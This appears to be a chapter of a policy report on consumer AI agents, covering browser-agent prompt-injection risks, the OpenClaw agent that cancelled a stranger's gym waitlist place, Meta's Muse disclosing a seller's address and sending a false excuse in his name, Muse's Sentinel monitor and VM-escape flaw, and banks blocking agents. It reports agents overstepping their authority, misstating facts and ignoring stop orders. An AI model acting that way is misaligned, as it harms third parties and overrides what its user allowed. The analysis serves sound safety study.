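For Maya's hotel searches, the firm could start by limiting the agent to a list of approved travel sites. This would reduce how much untrusted content it reads and how many places it could send data. The firm could also give the agent its own browser profile and a travel account that can reserve rooms but not see other employees' trips. Even a successful attack would then not expose any customer database. TechTarget's *Evaluating browser security in the AI search era* reports that some companies already use several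 browsers, depending on how sensitive the work is.

Logs help afterwards, but only if they distinguish the agent from the employee. When the agent works in Maya's session, the hotel's website and her company's own systems may record every click as hers. A separate account for the agent solves much of this problem, and monitoring software can help with the rest. Palo Alto Networks' *AI and the New Browser Security Landscape* describes an extension that finds AI browsers in use, shows what employees upload and copy, and blocks risky activity. Palo Alto Networks sells its own browser for business, so it gains if firms follow its advice not to adopt consumer AI browsers.

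### What a private user can do

At home, Maya has no administrator to make a list of approved sites. She depends largely on the options that the agent's maker provides.

| Control | At work | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the agent | The firm can turn it off for everyone | Maya can decide not to use it |
| Restricting sites | The firm sets a list | She chooses which sites to sign in to for a task |
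| Separating accounts | The firm creates a login with few rights | She can set up a second browser profile |
| Confirming actions | The firm can decide who approves what | The maker decides which actions need her confirmation |
| Keeping logs | The security team can search them | She has whatever history the product shows her |

OpenAI recommends that Atlas users keep the agent logged out when the task doesn't need an account, or limit it to particular sites. Fortune (2025) describes this logged-out mode and Watch Mode, which is meant to keep users aware of what the agent does on sensitive sites. Of the two, only logged-out mode removes the agent's access to the user's accounts. It works well for finding a cottage but can't be used to rearrange a pharmacy delivery, which requires an account.

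OpenAI also advises people to give narrow instructions. "Find the date of my dentist appointment" leaves less room for a malicious email to influence the agent than "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". Narrow instructions are easy to give, but they don't enforce a limit on what the agent can do.

Atlas is designed to ask for confirmation before consequential steps such as purchases and emails. Anthropic's figures on Claude Code suggest that people who see many such requests tend to stop reading them. The software also has to recognise which steps are consequential, and this is harder in a browser. Chen and colleagues note that a single click can confirm a destructive operation. A program checking a coding agent can inspect the text of a command, but one checking a browser agent may detect only a click on a button marked "Continue".

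Maya's best protection at home is probably a second browser profile that has never been logged in to her bank or main email account. Keeping the agent out of her email is especially important because anyone who can read it may be able to reset her other passwords. She could use the second profile to sign the agent in to a supermarket or cinema site and lose little if something went wrong. But few people are likely to set this up unless the product does it for them.

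### Banning at work what companies sell for use at home

A firm may block browser agents that its employees use at home. This difference can be justified up to a point. Maya's employer holds data about thousands of customers who never agreed to give an agent access to it, and one successful attack could expose them all. At home, Maya mostly risks her own money and privacy, and adults may take such risks if they understand them. Some of Gartner's reasons for blocking browser agents, such as employees skipping their training, don't apply at home.

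But the complaint about default settings applies more strongly at home. A firm can change the defaults and has people whose job is to do so, while most consumers will keep whatever the maker chose. Consumers are also less able to judge the risk. Maya can't test her agent against 129 attacks, and a success rate in a safety report won't tell her whether it is safe to use with her bank. A loss that a company would barely notice could be a month's rent for her. Her inbox also contains messages from friends and relatives who did not agree to the risk either.

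Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn* reported a harsher verdict in July 2026. That verdict seems too broad for an agent that searches for cottages while logged out, because the worst likely result is a bad recommendation. It is much more persuasive for an agent that can use every account open in the browser from the first day.

Selling a browser agent to consumers is therefore easiest to defend when its maker does some of the work that a firm's security team would do. The agent could start logged out, ask for access to one site at a time, and lose that access when the task ends. Email and banking could stay off until the user turns them on, and some banks and websites may refuse agents anyway. If these defaults make the product too inconvenient to sell, much of its convenience probably came from access that users had little means of protecting.

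## A personal agent that removed a stranger from a gym waiting list

ABC News, the Australian broadcaster, reported on 10 August 2026 that an agent whose user wanted a place in a gym class had cancelled a stranger's place on a waiting list. The agent could not restore it. Unlike in a prompt injection, where an outsider misleads the agent, nobody had misled this one.

### What OpenClaw is

The user, Andrew Bird from Melbourne, was running OpenClaw. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) defines OpenClaw as an open-source agent tool that runs on the user's own device and connects to messaging services. It is what Zhu and Cai call a harness, so it needs a separate model. According to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a copy of a BBC report, Bird used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and sent his requests through WhatsApp. The incident happened in April 2026, the same month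 that an agent running the same model deleted PocketOS's database.

People give OpenClaw a lot of access, including to websites, calendars, email and payment services, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* says OpenClaw needs access to all of a user's data and systems to work as a true personal assistant. Bird had already used it to manage his email and calendar and to book restaurants.

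Some users buy a separate computer for the agent. *Lobster Boil* (om.co, 2026) describes an AI engineer who did this to keep OpenClaw off his own machine, then let it handle his email and control his lights. A separate computer protects the files on the user's main one, but not an email account the agent can access, and it would not have protected the other members of Bird's gym.

Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, announced in February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI and planned to transfer the project to an independent foundation, as Willison reported. Anyone can download the program and run it at home, so the only company involved in an agent's actions may be the one that supplies the model.

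### The requests and replies

Bird told ABC News that he found booking classes a chore. He asked the agent for a spot in one of the gym's popular morning classes. Minutes later, the agent reported that it had found a way to book him into classes much further ahead than the gym allowed.

He was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that, as a test, it had tried to cancel the spot of the person in first place, and that the cancellation had gone through. "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already," it wrote.

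Bird told the agent to undo this. It answered that it couldn't, and that the person would have to rejoin at the back of the list. According to Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026), it apologised, promised to try a dry run first in future, and said it would not touch anyone else's spot. Bird then had it draft an email warning the software supplier about the weakness, and approved the email before it went out.

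Accounts differ on the order of events. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* says the agent cancelled the reservation before Bird asked about the waiting list, while Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* says it cancelled the reservation after he asked. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, quotes a passage in which the agent "came back" and told Bird what it had done, which fits either order. If the cancellation came first, Bird's question about the list cannot have caused it.

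The reports also differ on his final place on the waiting list. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System* says that he took first place and got his class. The agent's message puts him third, which seems more likely, since removing one person ahead of someone in fourth place would move him up to third. The other reports do not confirm that he got into the class. The reports also disagree about the early bookings. NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System* describes them as both "months" and "several weeks" ahead, while Tom's Hardware says the agent only offered to make them.

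Nobody independent seems to have confirmed Bird's story, and most of what is known comes from him and his messages. He works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, which Information Age says led to considerable public scepticism. He has since deleted his blog post about the incident and declined a BBC interview, and the booking software's supplier told ABC News that it does not discuss specific security matters. The story is still plausible, because agents have taken unauthorised steps in tests. The Next Web reports that the UK's AI Security Institute logged 19 such actions across 122 test runs.

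### Four causes

One cause was an open-ended request. The security researcher Florian Roth, whom The Next Web quotes, points out that Bird asked to move to first place when the gym offered no legitimate way to do that. A human assistant would probably have said so. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* replies that booking is what AI companies usually advertise, and asks whether Bird was supposed to add "without hacking anything". The TechRadar writer Graham Barlow now tells his agents to stick to what any normal customer could do, and to check with him before doing something they cannot undo. These instructions cover both the early bookings and the cancellation, but an agent may not follow them.

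How the agent acted was a separate failure. Even if Bird's question invited it to look for a way up the list, it could have described what it found and waited. Instead, it tested the cancellation on a real person's reservation, which did the same harm as cancelling it on purpose. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that this was a "textbook alignment failure", in which the agent took the goal literally and used methods the user had not anticipated.

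The gym's software should have refused the cancellation. Shafiabady thinks such fragile systems are the real risk, since AI only found an existing weakness faster than a person would have. Before agents, a badly protected waiting list was fairly safe because hardly anyone would spend an evening looking for a way to jump the queue for a pilates class. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) suggests that billions of agents could soon be acting for people, which would remove that protection.

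Finally, nobody was in a position to stop the agent. Bird learned of the cancellation from a message sent afterward, and he had no security team watching the agent. Yet the agent did wait for his approval before sending the email to the software supplier. If it had also waited before the cancellation, he could have refused.

Correcting the gym's software would have been the most reliable fix, because it would also have protected members from other people's agents and from dishonest humans. But Bird could not correct it, and probably could not have known that it was flawed.

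### Who was responsible

Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told ABC News that software cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. He said liability could fall on the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model or the operator of the vulnerable system. Each of them could have done something to prevent the harm.

| Party | What it could have done | What counts in its favour |
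|---|---|---|
| Bird | Required the agent to ask before changing anything | He did not ask it to remove anyone |
| OpenClaw's maintainers | Made approval the default for cancellations | They did not choose the task or the model |
| Anthropic | Trained the model to refuse | It did not make OpenClaw or set up this agent |
| The gym and its software supplier | Blocked cancellations by anyone else | They had not agreed to let an agent test their system |

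Steinberger called the case "pretty fun" and told Information Age that it could have happened with any harness. If so, that is a reason to add an approval step to all of them. He added that the latest models from the leading labs usually reject such behaviour, but if Bird was using Opus 4.6, a leading lab's model did not reject it this time. Anthropic did not respond to ABC News.

The AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* page lists Bird as the deployer, Anthropic and Steinberger as developers, and the member removed from the waiting list among those harmed. These labels describe roles and do not establish who was at fault.

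Australian law doesn't clearly settle the question either. Delaney thinks current law might cover an individual who behaved recklessly or a firm whose service was faulty. Much depends on what the user authorised, which risks people could reasonably have anticipated, and whether the conduct took place in trade or commerce. IBTimes UK describes three computer offences that might apply, but all require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Bird seems to have learned of the cancellation only after it happened, so these offences would be hard to apply to him. No charges have been reported.

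He still bears some moral responsibility, because he chose to give the agent live access and stood to gain from it. According to the usual account of the order of events, he also knew when he asked about the waiting list that the agent could get around one of the gym's rules. But he had much less power to prevent this kind of harm than the companies that build agents and booking systems.

Holding users responsible also does little for a victim who can't find the user. In an earlier case, an agent published an angry blog post about a programmer who had rejected its code. Nobody had claimed the agent by the time PC Gamer published *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*.

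### What a user's consent cannot cover

Bird could reasonably accept the risk that an agent would lose his own bookings, but he could not accept a risk on behalf of the person at the front of the waiting list, who had never heard of his agent. An agent's authority comes from its user, and Bird had no authority over another member's place.

Drivers also put strangers at risk without asking for their consent, but they have to follow rules meant to keep the risk low, and in many countries they must carry insurance for the people they injure. Users of personal agents have few comparable duties. Zhu and Cai want third parties to have notice, a way to complain and a remedy, and the removed member apparently had none of these. IBTimes UK found nothing to suggest that anyone had told the member why their booking disappeared.

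An agent can fairly take a place that someone else wanted. If Bird's agent had booked the last place in a class the moment booking opened, someone else would have missed out, but under the rules that applied to every member. The cancellation was wrong because it broke the rules that decide who gets a place. The early bookings have the same problem on a smaller scale, since they take places before members who keep to the limit can try for them, although Bird could cancel those bookings himself.

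Bird's convenience also could not make up for the stranger's loss. The agent moved Bird up one place and took the person at the front off the list altogether. Although a benefit to the user can justify a risk to that user, one this small cannot justify taking something from a stranger.

The loss may also have been easier to repair than the agent's reply suggested. The agent could not restore the place, but the gym's staff might have been able to if Bird had phoned them before the class. Reports of his email to the supplier mention the weakness in the software but not the person who lost their place.

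Other agents have affected people who never agreed to their use. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes a software engineer who gave OpenClaw access to his text messages. He says the agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed random contacts.

### How a user could have known

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) responded on 11 August by advising individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to avoid giving them broad access or decision-making authority. The six agencies had given organisations similar advice in May. ASD also recommended that a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, especially when it may interact with third-party services or other users.

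The gym login let the agent do something that neither Bird nor, presumably, the gym expected. Booking a class looks like a low-risk task, since it involves little money and no secrets, and the worst likely mistake is a class on the wrong day. Even a careful user who considered the worst thing the agent could do with the login would have missed this risk. An organisation can examine its own systems before it connects an agent to them, but a private user usually can't examine someone else's.

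ASD's advice about other users is more helpful because it doesn't require any knowledge of the gym's software. Bird knew he could only move up the waiting list if someone ahead of him left. Before handing over a task, a user can ask whether success would make someone else lose out. By that test, booking a class with plenty of free places is fine, but moving up a waiting list or getting a table at a full restaurant calls for much more care.

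Read literally, though, the advice would require a person to review almost everything an agent does online, since nearly every website is a third-party service. Anthropic's trial with Claude Code suggests that people who have to approve that much tend to stop reading the requests. Men's Fitness' *AI assistant hacked Australian gym* offers a narrower rule that requires approval before an agent cancels, buys, sends, deletes or modifies anything that affects another person. This rule would have covered the cancellation but let the agent look up class times without approval.

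This rule, too, works only if something outside the model enforces it, and few home users can set such limits for a gym's website. The simplest substitute is for users to let the agent find a class and then book it themselves, which takes a minute or two. ASD also told organisations that run online services to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses quickly, and to check software for those weaknesses, which would do more to protect other people on a waiting list.

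### When the user bears the loss

In another case from 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted the email of a safety researcher at Meta. Engadget says it did so repeatedly, even after the researcher had told it many times to stop. Noticing the problem while it was happening, which Bird never had the chance to do, was not enough. To be sure of stopping an agent, a user has to be able to shut down the program or cut off its access.

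The researcher may well have lost more than the gym member, since a mailbox can hold years of correspondence and a missed class is a minor disappointment. But the researcher's decision to use the agent is easier to defend, because the researcher bore most of the loss and probably understood the danger better than most people would. Consent is weaker when users don't know what they are risking, so the same defence would not fully apply to someone who installed OpenClaw after watching an enthusiastic video about it.

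Users who could lose their own email also have a strong reason to keep a backup or limit the agent's access. They have less reason to take such care when a stranger would bear the loss. Bird, who had lost very little himself, told ABC News that the incident was a warning to use the agent responsibly but "not the end of the world".

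## Meta's Muse and access controls on personal devices

OpenClaw leaves most safety decisions to whoever installs it. Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, comes with a permission system designed for people with no technical experience. Within three weeks of the launch, Muse had sent a stranger to a user's home, and Meta found no breach of the user's settings.

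### How Muse sold a keyboard

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace for CA$15 and let Muse deal with the buyers as an experiment. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes how a buyer called Usman asked on a Saturday in late September whether the keyboard was still available. Muse immediately said yes, agreed a price with him and sent him Robb's address.

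NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* describes Robb's screenshots, which show that Usman reached the building at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages. At 9:27 he got an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb did not know anyone was coming. Usman, who had brought his wife and daughter, left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

Muse then apologised to Usman in Robb's name, claiming that Robb had got "tied up", and only afterwards told Robb what had happened. This excuse was false too. Robb had missed the meeting because nobody had told him about it. Usman believed throughout that he was writing to Robb.

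The two men later cleared up the misunderstanding, and Usman came back to buy something else. The harm was small, but Robb pointed out that a stranger could have turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable.

### What "always allow" covered

Robb at first said that he had never agreed to share his address or accept the offer. After going through the records with Meta's staff, he added that he had chosen "Allow Always" when Muse asked during setup to send messages to Marketplace buyers. Smartmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, a Czech report, explains that he could have allowed this just once instead, and that the messages followed a template that included the pickup address he had entered.

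Robb had given Muse standing permission to send messages, and Muse used it to answer a question about the keyboard, accept a price, disclose where he lived and say that he was at home. He expected Muse to check with him before accepting any offer.

Muse treated permission to use Robb's address as permission to disclose it, but people routinely distinguish the two. A plumber, for example, needs a customer's address to do the job but shouldn't give it to the next customer. Still, a buyer needs to know where a keyboard is to collect it, and a human assistant told to handle the sale might have sent the address too, though the assistant would probably have asked Robb first whether he would be in. A sensible permission would therefore let Muse send the address to a buyer only after Robb had confirmed the time.

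Robb's permission couldn't have justified telling Usman that Robb was at home. Usman was a third party who lost an evening because of that message, and he couldn't have known that software had written it. Robb suggested labelling such messages "Sent By Muse", which wouldn't have made the statement true, though Usman might have waited less patiently for someone to come down.

According to Robb, Meta promised to explain the permission's scope more clearly. Clearer wording should help, but it is not enough if the user can only choose between approving every message and approving none. Suppose a seller has ten items listed and exchanges 20 messages about each. Approving every message would mean 200 prompts, which few people would keep reading. If Muse asked only before accepting an offer or giving out the address, the seller might face 20 prompts, all about important decisions.

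After the failed sale, Robb told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup, and it said it would, but an agent can fail to follow an instruction. *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Muse also mishandled another of his items, apparently suggesting to a buyer that he would take $100 less than his minimum. Meta acknowledged that error without further comment.

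The two failures need different remedies. Robb had misunderstood the permission he gave for the keyboard, so a better permission screen might have prevented that sale. He had stated his minimum price for the other item, and Muse got it wrong anyway. A program could refuse to register any sale below the minimum, but it is harder to stop an agent from hinting at a lower price in an ordinary chat message.

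### Where Muse runs and when it asks

Muse runs mainly in the cloud rather than on the user's phone. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that each user's agent has its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. The machine has a browser and stores the user's data and the credentials for connected services. Muse can therefore keep working after the user closes the app.

In *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), Meta engineer Tarek Sheasha explains that Meta assumed the agent would make mistakes and that attackers would sometimes reach it through the data it reads. The agent runs in an isolated compartment of the virtual machine, and even administrator rights inside that compartment don't extend to the rest of the machine. More sensitive services, including the credential store, run outside the compartment.

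One of those services is the Sentinel, a separate agent that checks everything Muse tries to send to the internet. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that the Sentinel can allow an action, block it or ask the user. Permissions can cover a single task, service, transaction or period of time. Meta wants to avoid approval fatigue, so Muse lets lower-risk actions proceed once the user has authorised them.

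The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations use this kind of control outside the model, and it gives Muse's users more protection than OpenClaw gave Andrew Bird. But the Sentinel checks actions against the permissions the user has granted. If Robb's standing permission covered messages to buyers, the Sentinel was unlikely to stop one containing his address.

According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (November 2026), a user can let Muse read email without letting it send any. Muse needs approval for every purchase, but for other tasks the user can decide whether it must keep asking and how long a permission lasts. The purchase rule protects a user who is buying, but Robb was selling, and his risk came from sending a message that involved no payment.

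Meta makes other choices for the user in advance. Facebook, Instagram and Threads connect automatically if the user signs up with an existing Meta account and keeps them in the same Accounts Centre. A setting that lets Meta use interactions with Muse to improve its AI is also on by default, although Meta says it removes names, email addresses and phone numbers, and excludes interactions containing private messages.

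Two of Meta's other choices protect users who never open the settings. Muse can log in to a service without exposing the password to the model, and it ignores one-time codes and password-reset links in a connected inbox. Ignoring those codes and links addresses one of the main dangers of giving an agent like Maya's access to email.

### What remains after access ends

A user can disconnect a service from Muse at any time, but that only prevents further access. Meta offers separate controls for the information Muse already has. The last column of this table is partly inferred because it depends on where the information has gone.

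| Step | What it does | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a service | Ends Muse's access to it | Anything Muse has already remembered from it |
| Telling Muse to forget a person or topic | Removes that memory | Messages Muse has already sent |
| Resetting Muse | Deletes all the user's Muse data | Copies that other people and companies hold |
| Turning off AI training | Ends the use of later interactions | Improvements Meta has already made using earlier ones |

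Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that an agent with access to a credit card account could read its whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. Similarly, a user can stop OpenAI's competing agents, called dots, from sharing memory with ChatGPT, but this doesn't automatically delete what they have already received.

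Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, but doing so could not remove his address from Usman's phone. Revoking access works best before an agent has used it, which is a good reason to connect one service at a time.

Veronica Rivera, who studies privacy at Georgia Tech, points out that an inbox also contains messages from friends and family. Meta says it does not link information about these people to any Meta account, or store it in a way that would let Meta reasonably identify them. This limits what Meta can do with the information, but Muse may still use it for the person who connected the inbox.

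Meta has also announced a version, planned for later in 2026, in which only the user holds the key to the virtual machine, so not even Meta can access the data. Until then, users have to rely partly on Meta's promises about what it does with data it could technically access.

### The dispute over messages on a Mac

On 19 September, Inc. columnist Jason Aten claimed that Muse had been reading his private messages. He had been discussing new iPhones with his podcast co-host when Muse suggested that the conversation would make a good column. It also flagged a message from his editor. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* reports that Aten remembered explicitly refusing Muse access to his messages.

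Muse told Aten that its Mac app had only read incoming notifications and passed the information to the app on his iPhone. Aten then found that Muse had been syncing the Mac's Messages database and had reached row 187,462, which he took to mean it could read far more than notifications. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* says he also confirmed that he had not given Muse Full Disk Access, the Mac permission needed to read that database.

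Meta disputes his account. Its spokesperson Andy Stone said the feature is entirely opt-in and that a user has to turn on both Full Disk Access and a Messages connector in Muse.

Muse's explanation is weak evidence, for the same reason as the PocketOS agent's "confession". The row number is better evidence that the app had reached the database, but it doesn't show how. Shivam (2026) notes in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* that only the user can grant an app Full Disk Access, in the Mac's settings. So either Aten granted it without realising or remembering, or Muse bypassed Apple's protection. The first seems more likely, because people often click through such screens, but no published evidence settles the matter.

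Even if Meta is right about the settings, many other people could turn on access to years of messages by accident if Aten could. He reviews technology for a living and used that Mac specifically to test agents.

### Flaws that settings could not fix

Permissions also fail when the software that enforces them has a flaw. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports a flaw that could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. A VM escape breaks out of a virtual machine, so it threatens the isolation that the whole design depends on.

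A different flaw affected Muse on the Mac. Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%* explains that malicious software already on the computer could have sent Muse's audio recordings to an outside server and compromised access to the user's account. Meta considered the risk low and fixed the flaw in September. An attacker who has already installed software on someone's Mac can do a lot of damage without Muse, so Meta has a point, but an agent with access to many accounts makes such an attack more rewarding.

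Meta pays outsiders to find flaws, and one of them reported another way to reach a user's emails and files. An attacker would have to get the user to ask Muse about a link to a malicious page, and the user would then have to click "allow" on a prompt that contained a security notice. Meta responded by making its warnings more prominent. That may help, but the final safeguard would still be the user's attention, and Anthropic's trial with Claude Code gives little reason to rely on that attention.

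### What Apple is changing on the Mac

Apple announced on 2 October that it would tighten Full Disk Access. Apple designed the permission for software such as backup programs, which need to copy everything. An agent can use the same permission to read a document, search for related messages and act on what it finds.

Apple did not name any company or say that the dispute over Muse was the reason. Muse was also not the only agent to use Full Disk Access. Lung (2026), in *Apple to tighten Mac data controls against AI agents and third-party apps*, reports that OpenAI had released an optional feature in August that needed this permission and let ChatGPT read and send a user's text messages. Apple warned that such access could also compromise the privacy of the people the user communicates with.

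The details came on 16 November in a test version of macOS 27.3. Previously, a single setting let an app send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control other apps. Apple has split it into one setting for assistive technology and another for apps that automate other apps. International Business Times Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* gives the example of a user who lets an agent work with Mail but not Messages. Users can also require an app to ask each time, and a sign in the menu bar shows when one app is controlling another.

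Full Disk Access is still available, but it takes more effort to grant. Tsai (2026) explains in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* that the default button now lets users choose particular folders, and that to give an app access to everything, they have to click "Bypass System Protections", click a red button for each type of data at risk, turn the access on, enter a password and confirm again. In one warning, quoted in Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*, Apple says that the Mac "will not be able to protect your data" from the app.

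It is hard to go through all this by accident, so the new screens address the most likely explanation of Aten's case. But they apply only to new requests. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) confirms that existing permissions remain valid, so a person who gave an agent full access in September will keep sharing everything until they change their settings.

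Tsai, who makes Mac software, also points out that an app can't tell the system which folders it needs, so its developer has to explain this to users and hope they choose correctly. He wants a read-only option because he would be more comfortable sharing data with an app that couldn't damage it. Another developer he quotes doubts that users will understand the choices. Others like the changes. The writer John Gruber thinks they give users more control.

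Muse offers read-only access for email but not for documents, which is a serious gap. An agent that only summarises documents does not need to change them, and with read-only access, a bad summary would leave them intact.

Apple's controls also cover only what happens on the Mac. They can stop Muse's Mac app from reading the Messages database. But Muse reached Robb's buyers through his Facebook account from a computer in the cloud, so even the strictest settings on his devices would not have kept his address from Usman.

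### Separate accounts in Windows and a phone in China

Microsoft, by contrast, began testing a feature in November 2025 that gives an agent its own Windows account and a separate desktop, called an agent workspace, where it can work while the user does something else. The agent has the rights of its own account, and Windows can record its actions separately from the user's. The feature was off by default, and only an administrator of the computer could turn it on.

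A separate account suits least privilege well. On a Mac, the user decides which of their data an app may reach, whereas in an agent workspace the agent starts as a different user and gets access to particular folders. But Microsoft's first test version gave agents access to common folders such as Documents and Downloads, where many people keep tax returns and passport scans. Microsoft later added a request for consent before an agent could open those folders.

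The Doubao phone, which went on sale in China in December 2025, let an agent do much more. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, supplied the agent, and ZTE made the phone. The agent could read the screen and tap buttons in other companies' apps, for example to compare prices across several shopping apps and place an order. It could do this because it was part of the phone's system software and had a permission that ordinary apps can't get. ByteDance said that users had to authorise this access and that the agent would hand control back to them for payments.

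Other companies had not agreed to any of it. Within days, users reported that WeChat, the messaging app that many people in China also use for payments, was logging them out, and shopping and payment apps also obstructed the agent. ByteDance then stopped the agent from operating WeChat and restricted its use in banking and payment apps, in some games, and for collecting rewards that apps offer to human users.

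| System | What the software enforces | What it leaves to the user | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS 27.3 | An app with access to some folders or apps can't reach other protected ones | Choosing them, or bypassing the protection | In testing in November 2026, with public release expected in December |
| Windows agent workspace | The agent works under its own account, with that account's rights | Turning it on and allowing access to folders | In testing from November 2025 |
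| Doubao phone | Some apps refuse the agent, and ByteDance blocks some uses | Authorising the agent and completing payments | Sold as an early version from December 2025 |

The apps that refused the Doubao agent could protect people other than its user. A WeChat conversation involves at least two people, and the phone's owner cannot consent on behalf of the others. But an app can also refuse an agent for commercial reasons, and a user may find it hard to tell which reason applies.

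### Managed work devices and private phones

An employer can settle many of these questions on a laptop it owns before an employee sees a permission screen. Its administrators can decide which agents the laptop runs, lock the privacy settings, and remove an app from every machine in an afternoon. An employee may never get the "Allow Always" option that Robb had to understand on his own.

Many employees also read work email on phones they own. IT Brew's *AI agents with access to internal systems are a security concern* describes Muse as an issue for firms that allow this, because it can access large amounts of data on phones that hold company information. Aten's case is a small example, since Muse picked up a work message from his editor on devices where he was trying out a consumer product.

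Suppose a sales manager keeps work email on her phone and connects Muse to the account to get a summary every morning. Customers' names, prices and complaints now pass through a computer in Meta's cloud. If she leaves the firm, her employer can close her email account but can't reset her Muse, and she has little reason to reset it herself. She accepted Meta's terms for herself but may have had no right to accept them for her employer or its customers.

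Dominik Angerer, chief executive of the software company Storyblok, told IT Brew that firms should consider issuing company devices or putting personal devices on a VPN, which routes their traffic through an encrypted connection. Company devices are the stronger option. A VPN can protect data on its way to the phone, but it does little to stop an agent from reading email there with the employee's permission, and even less if the agent connects to the email account directly from the cloud.

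The most useful limit is therefore often on the account. The firm can set its email system to block unapproved outside agents, whichever phone an employee uses. Many phones can also keep work apps in a separate area that the firm controls, without letting the firm see the employee's photographs. An employee can still copy a customer's complaint into Muse by hand, but that takes a deliberate act and exposes one message at a time.

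Employees may ignore a ban on private agents. Javed Hasan, who runs the security company Lineaje, thinks the productivity gain is strong enough to override people's caution. The sales manager would have less reason to connect her own agent if the company gave her an approved one for her morning summary. A small firm may find it cheaper to buy company phones for the two or three people who handle sensitive records than to try to control everyone's personal phone.

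### Whether device makers favour their own agents

Companies that control devices and large apps often have their own AI products, so they can gain by making other companies' agents harder to use. Angerer says concern about assistants began with Apple's Siri, because it reads emails off the screen to summarise them. Siri is part of the system, so Apple doesn't have to persuade users to click through a series of warnings before Siri can help them. A rival with an equally careful agent might lose customers because of those warnings.

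Apple also decides who gets an exemption. Makers of backup software and assistive technology can apply to keep the simpler process for new users. An agent's developer might argue that its product is assistive too, since a person who can't use a keyboard may rely on it to write messages. Apple would then have to decide whether a competitor qualifies for the exemption.

In Apple's defence, the new controls apply to every outside app that requests the access, and a determined user can still grant all of it. Apple has also kept existing permissions in force, which it would be unlikely to do if its main aim were to drive out agents people already use. Tsai quotes one commentator who thinks the changes arguably make the Mac friendlier to agents. An agent with Full Disk Access can also expose everything on the computer, so the danger is real regardless of who points it out.

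These replies justify the warnings, but not a lighter standard for Apple's own products. If Siri reads the same messages as ChatGPT and sends them off the device, its users should get an equally clear explanation and be able to refuse just as easily. Apple could also publish its criteria for exemptions and let rejected developers appeal.

The suspicion that a company is restricting a rival's AI agent to protect its own business is harder to answer when users can't override the restriction. A Mac owner who thinks Apple is exaggerating the risks can click through the warnings and give the agent full access, but owners of the Doubao phone could not make WeChat accept their agent. WeChat's owner, Tencent, competes in AI with ByteDance, Doubao's developer, although people at WeChat said that existing security checks might have caused the logouts. Amazon, which has its own shopping assistant, has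 banned Muse from shopping on its website, according to TechRadar.

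## Agents that spend money and use bank accounts

Axios reported in late October 2026 that large US banks had found outside AI agents working in their customers' accounts. Many customers had given the agents their usernames and passwords. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, the Axios reporter Madison Mills said the agents were largely following their users' instructions, though without the banks' permission. Some seemed to have gone beyond their instructions, including one that phoned a bank with a complaint without first asking the account holder.

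Axios relied on unnamed sources for much of this, and Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* points out that the Axios report does not establish any financial loss. There is decent evidence that customers share passwords with agents, but much weaker evidence that the agents have done damage.

In this dispute, "unauthorised" can mean without the user's permission, without the bank's permission, or unauthorised in law. An agent that pays an electricity bill at its user's request has the user's permission but may lack the bank's, because most banks require customers to log in themselves. An agent that pays the wrong bill also lacks the user's permission. The lack of either permission does not settle whether the payment is unauthorised in law, which largely determines whether the bank has to refund it.

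### How the banks responded

Several banks had already begun to act when Axios published its report. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) traces their concern to the launch of Meta's Muse a few weeks earlier.

| Institution | Policy on agents that use a customer's login | What it allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks them | Read-only data through open banking providers |
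| Charles Schwab | Blocks them | Planned connections that show information but can't move money |
| Citi | Does not permit them | Limited read-only data through some open banking providers |
| Wells Fargo | No outright block | Use of an agent at the customer's own risk |

Open banking lets customers share account data with another company through a connection the bank has approved, so they don't have to give that company their password.

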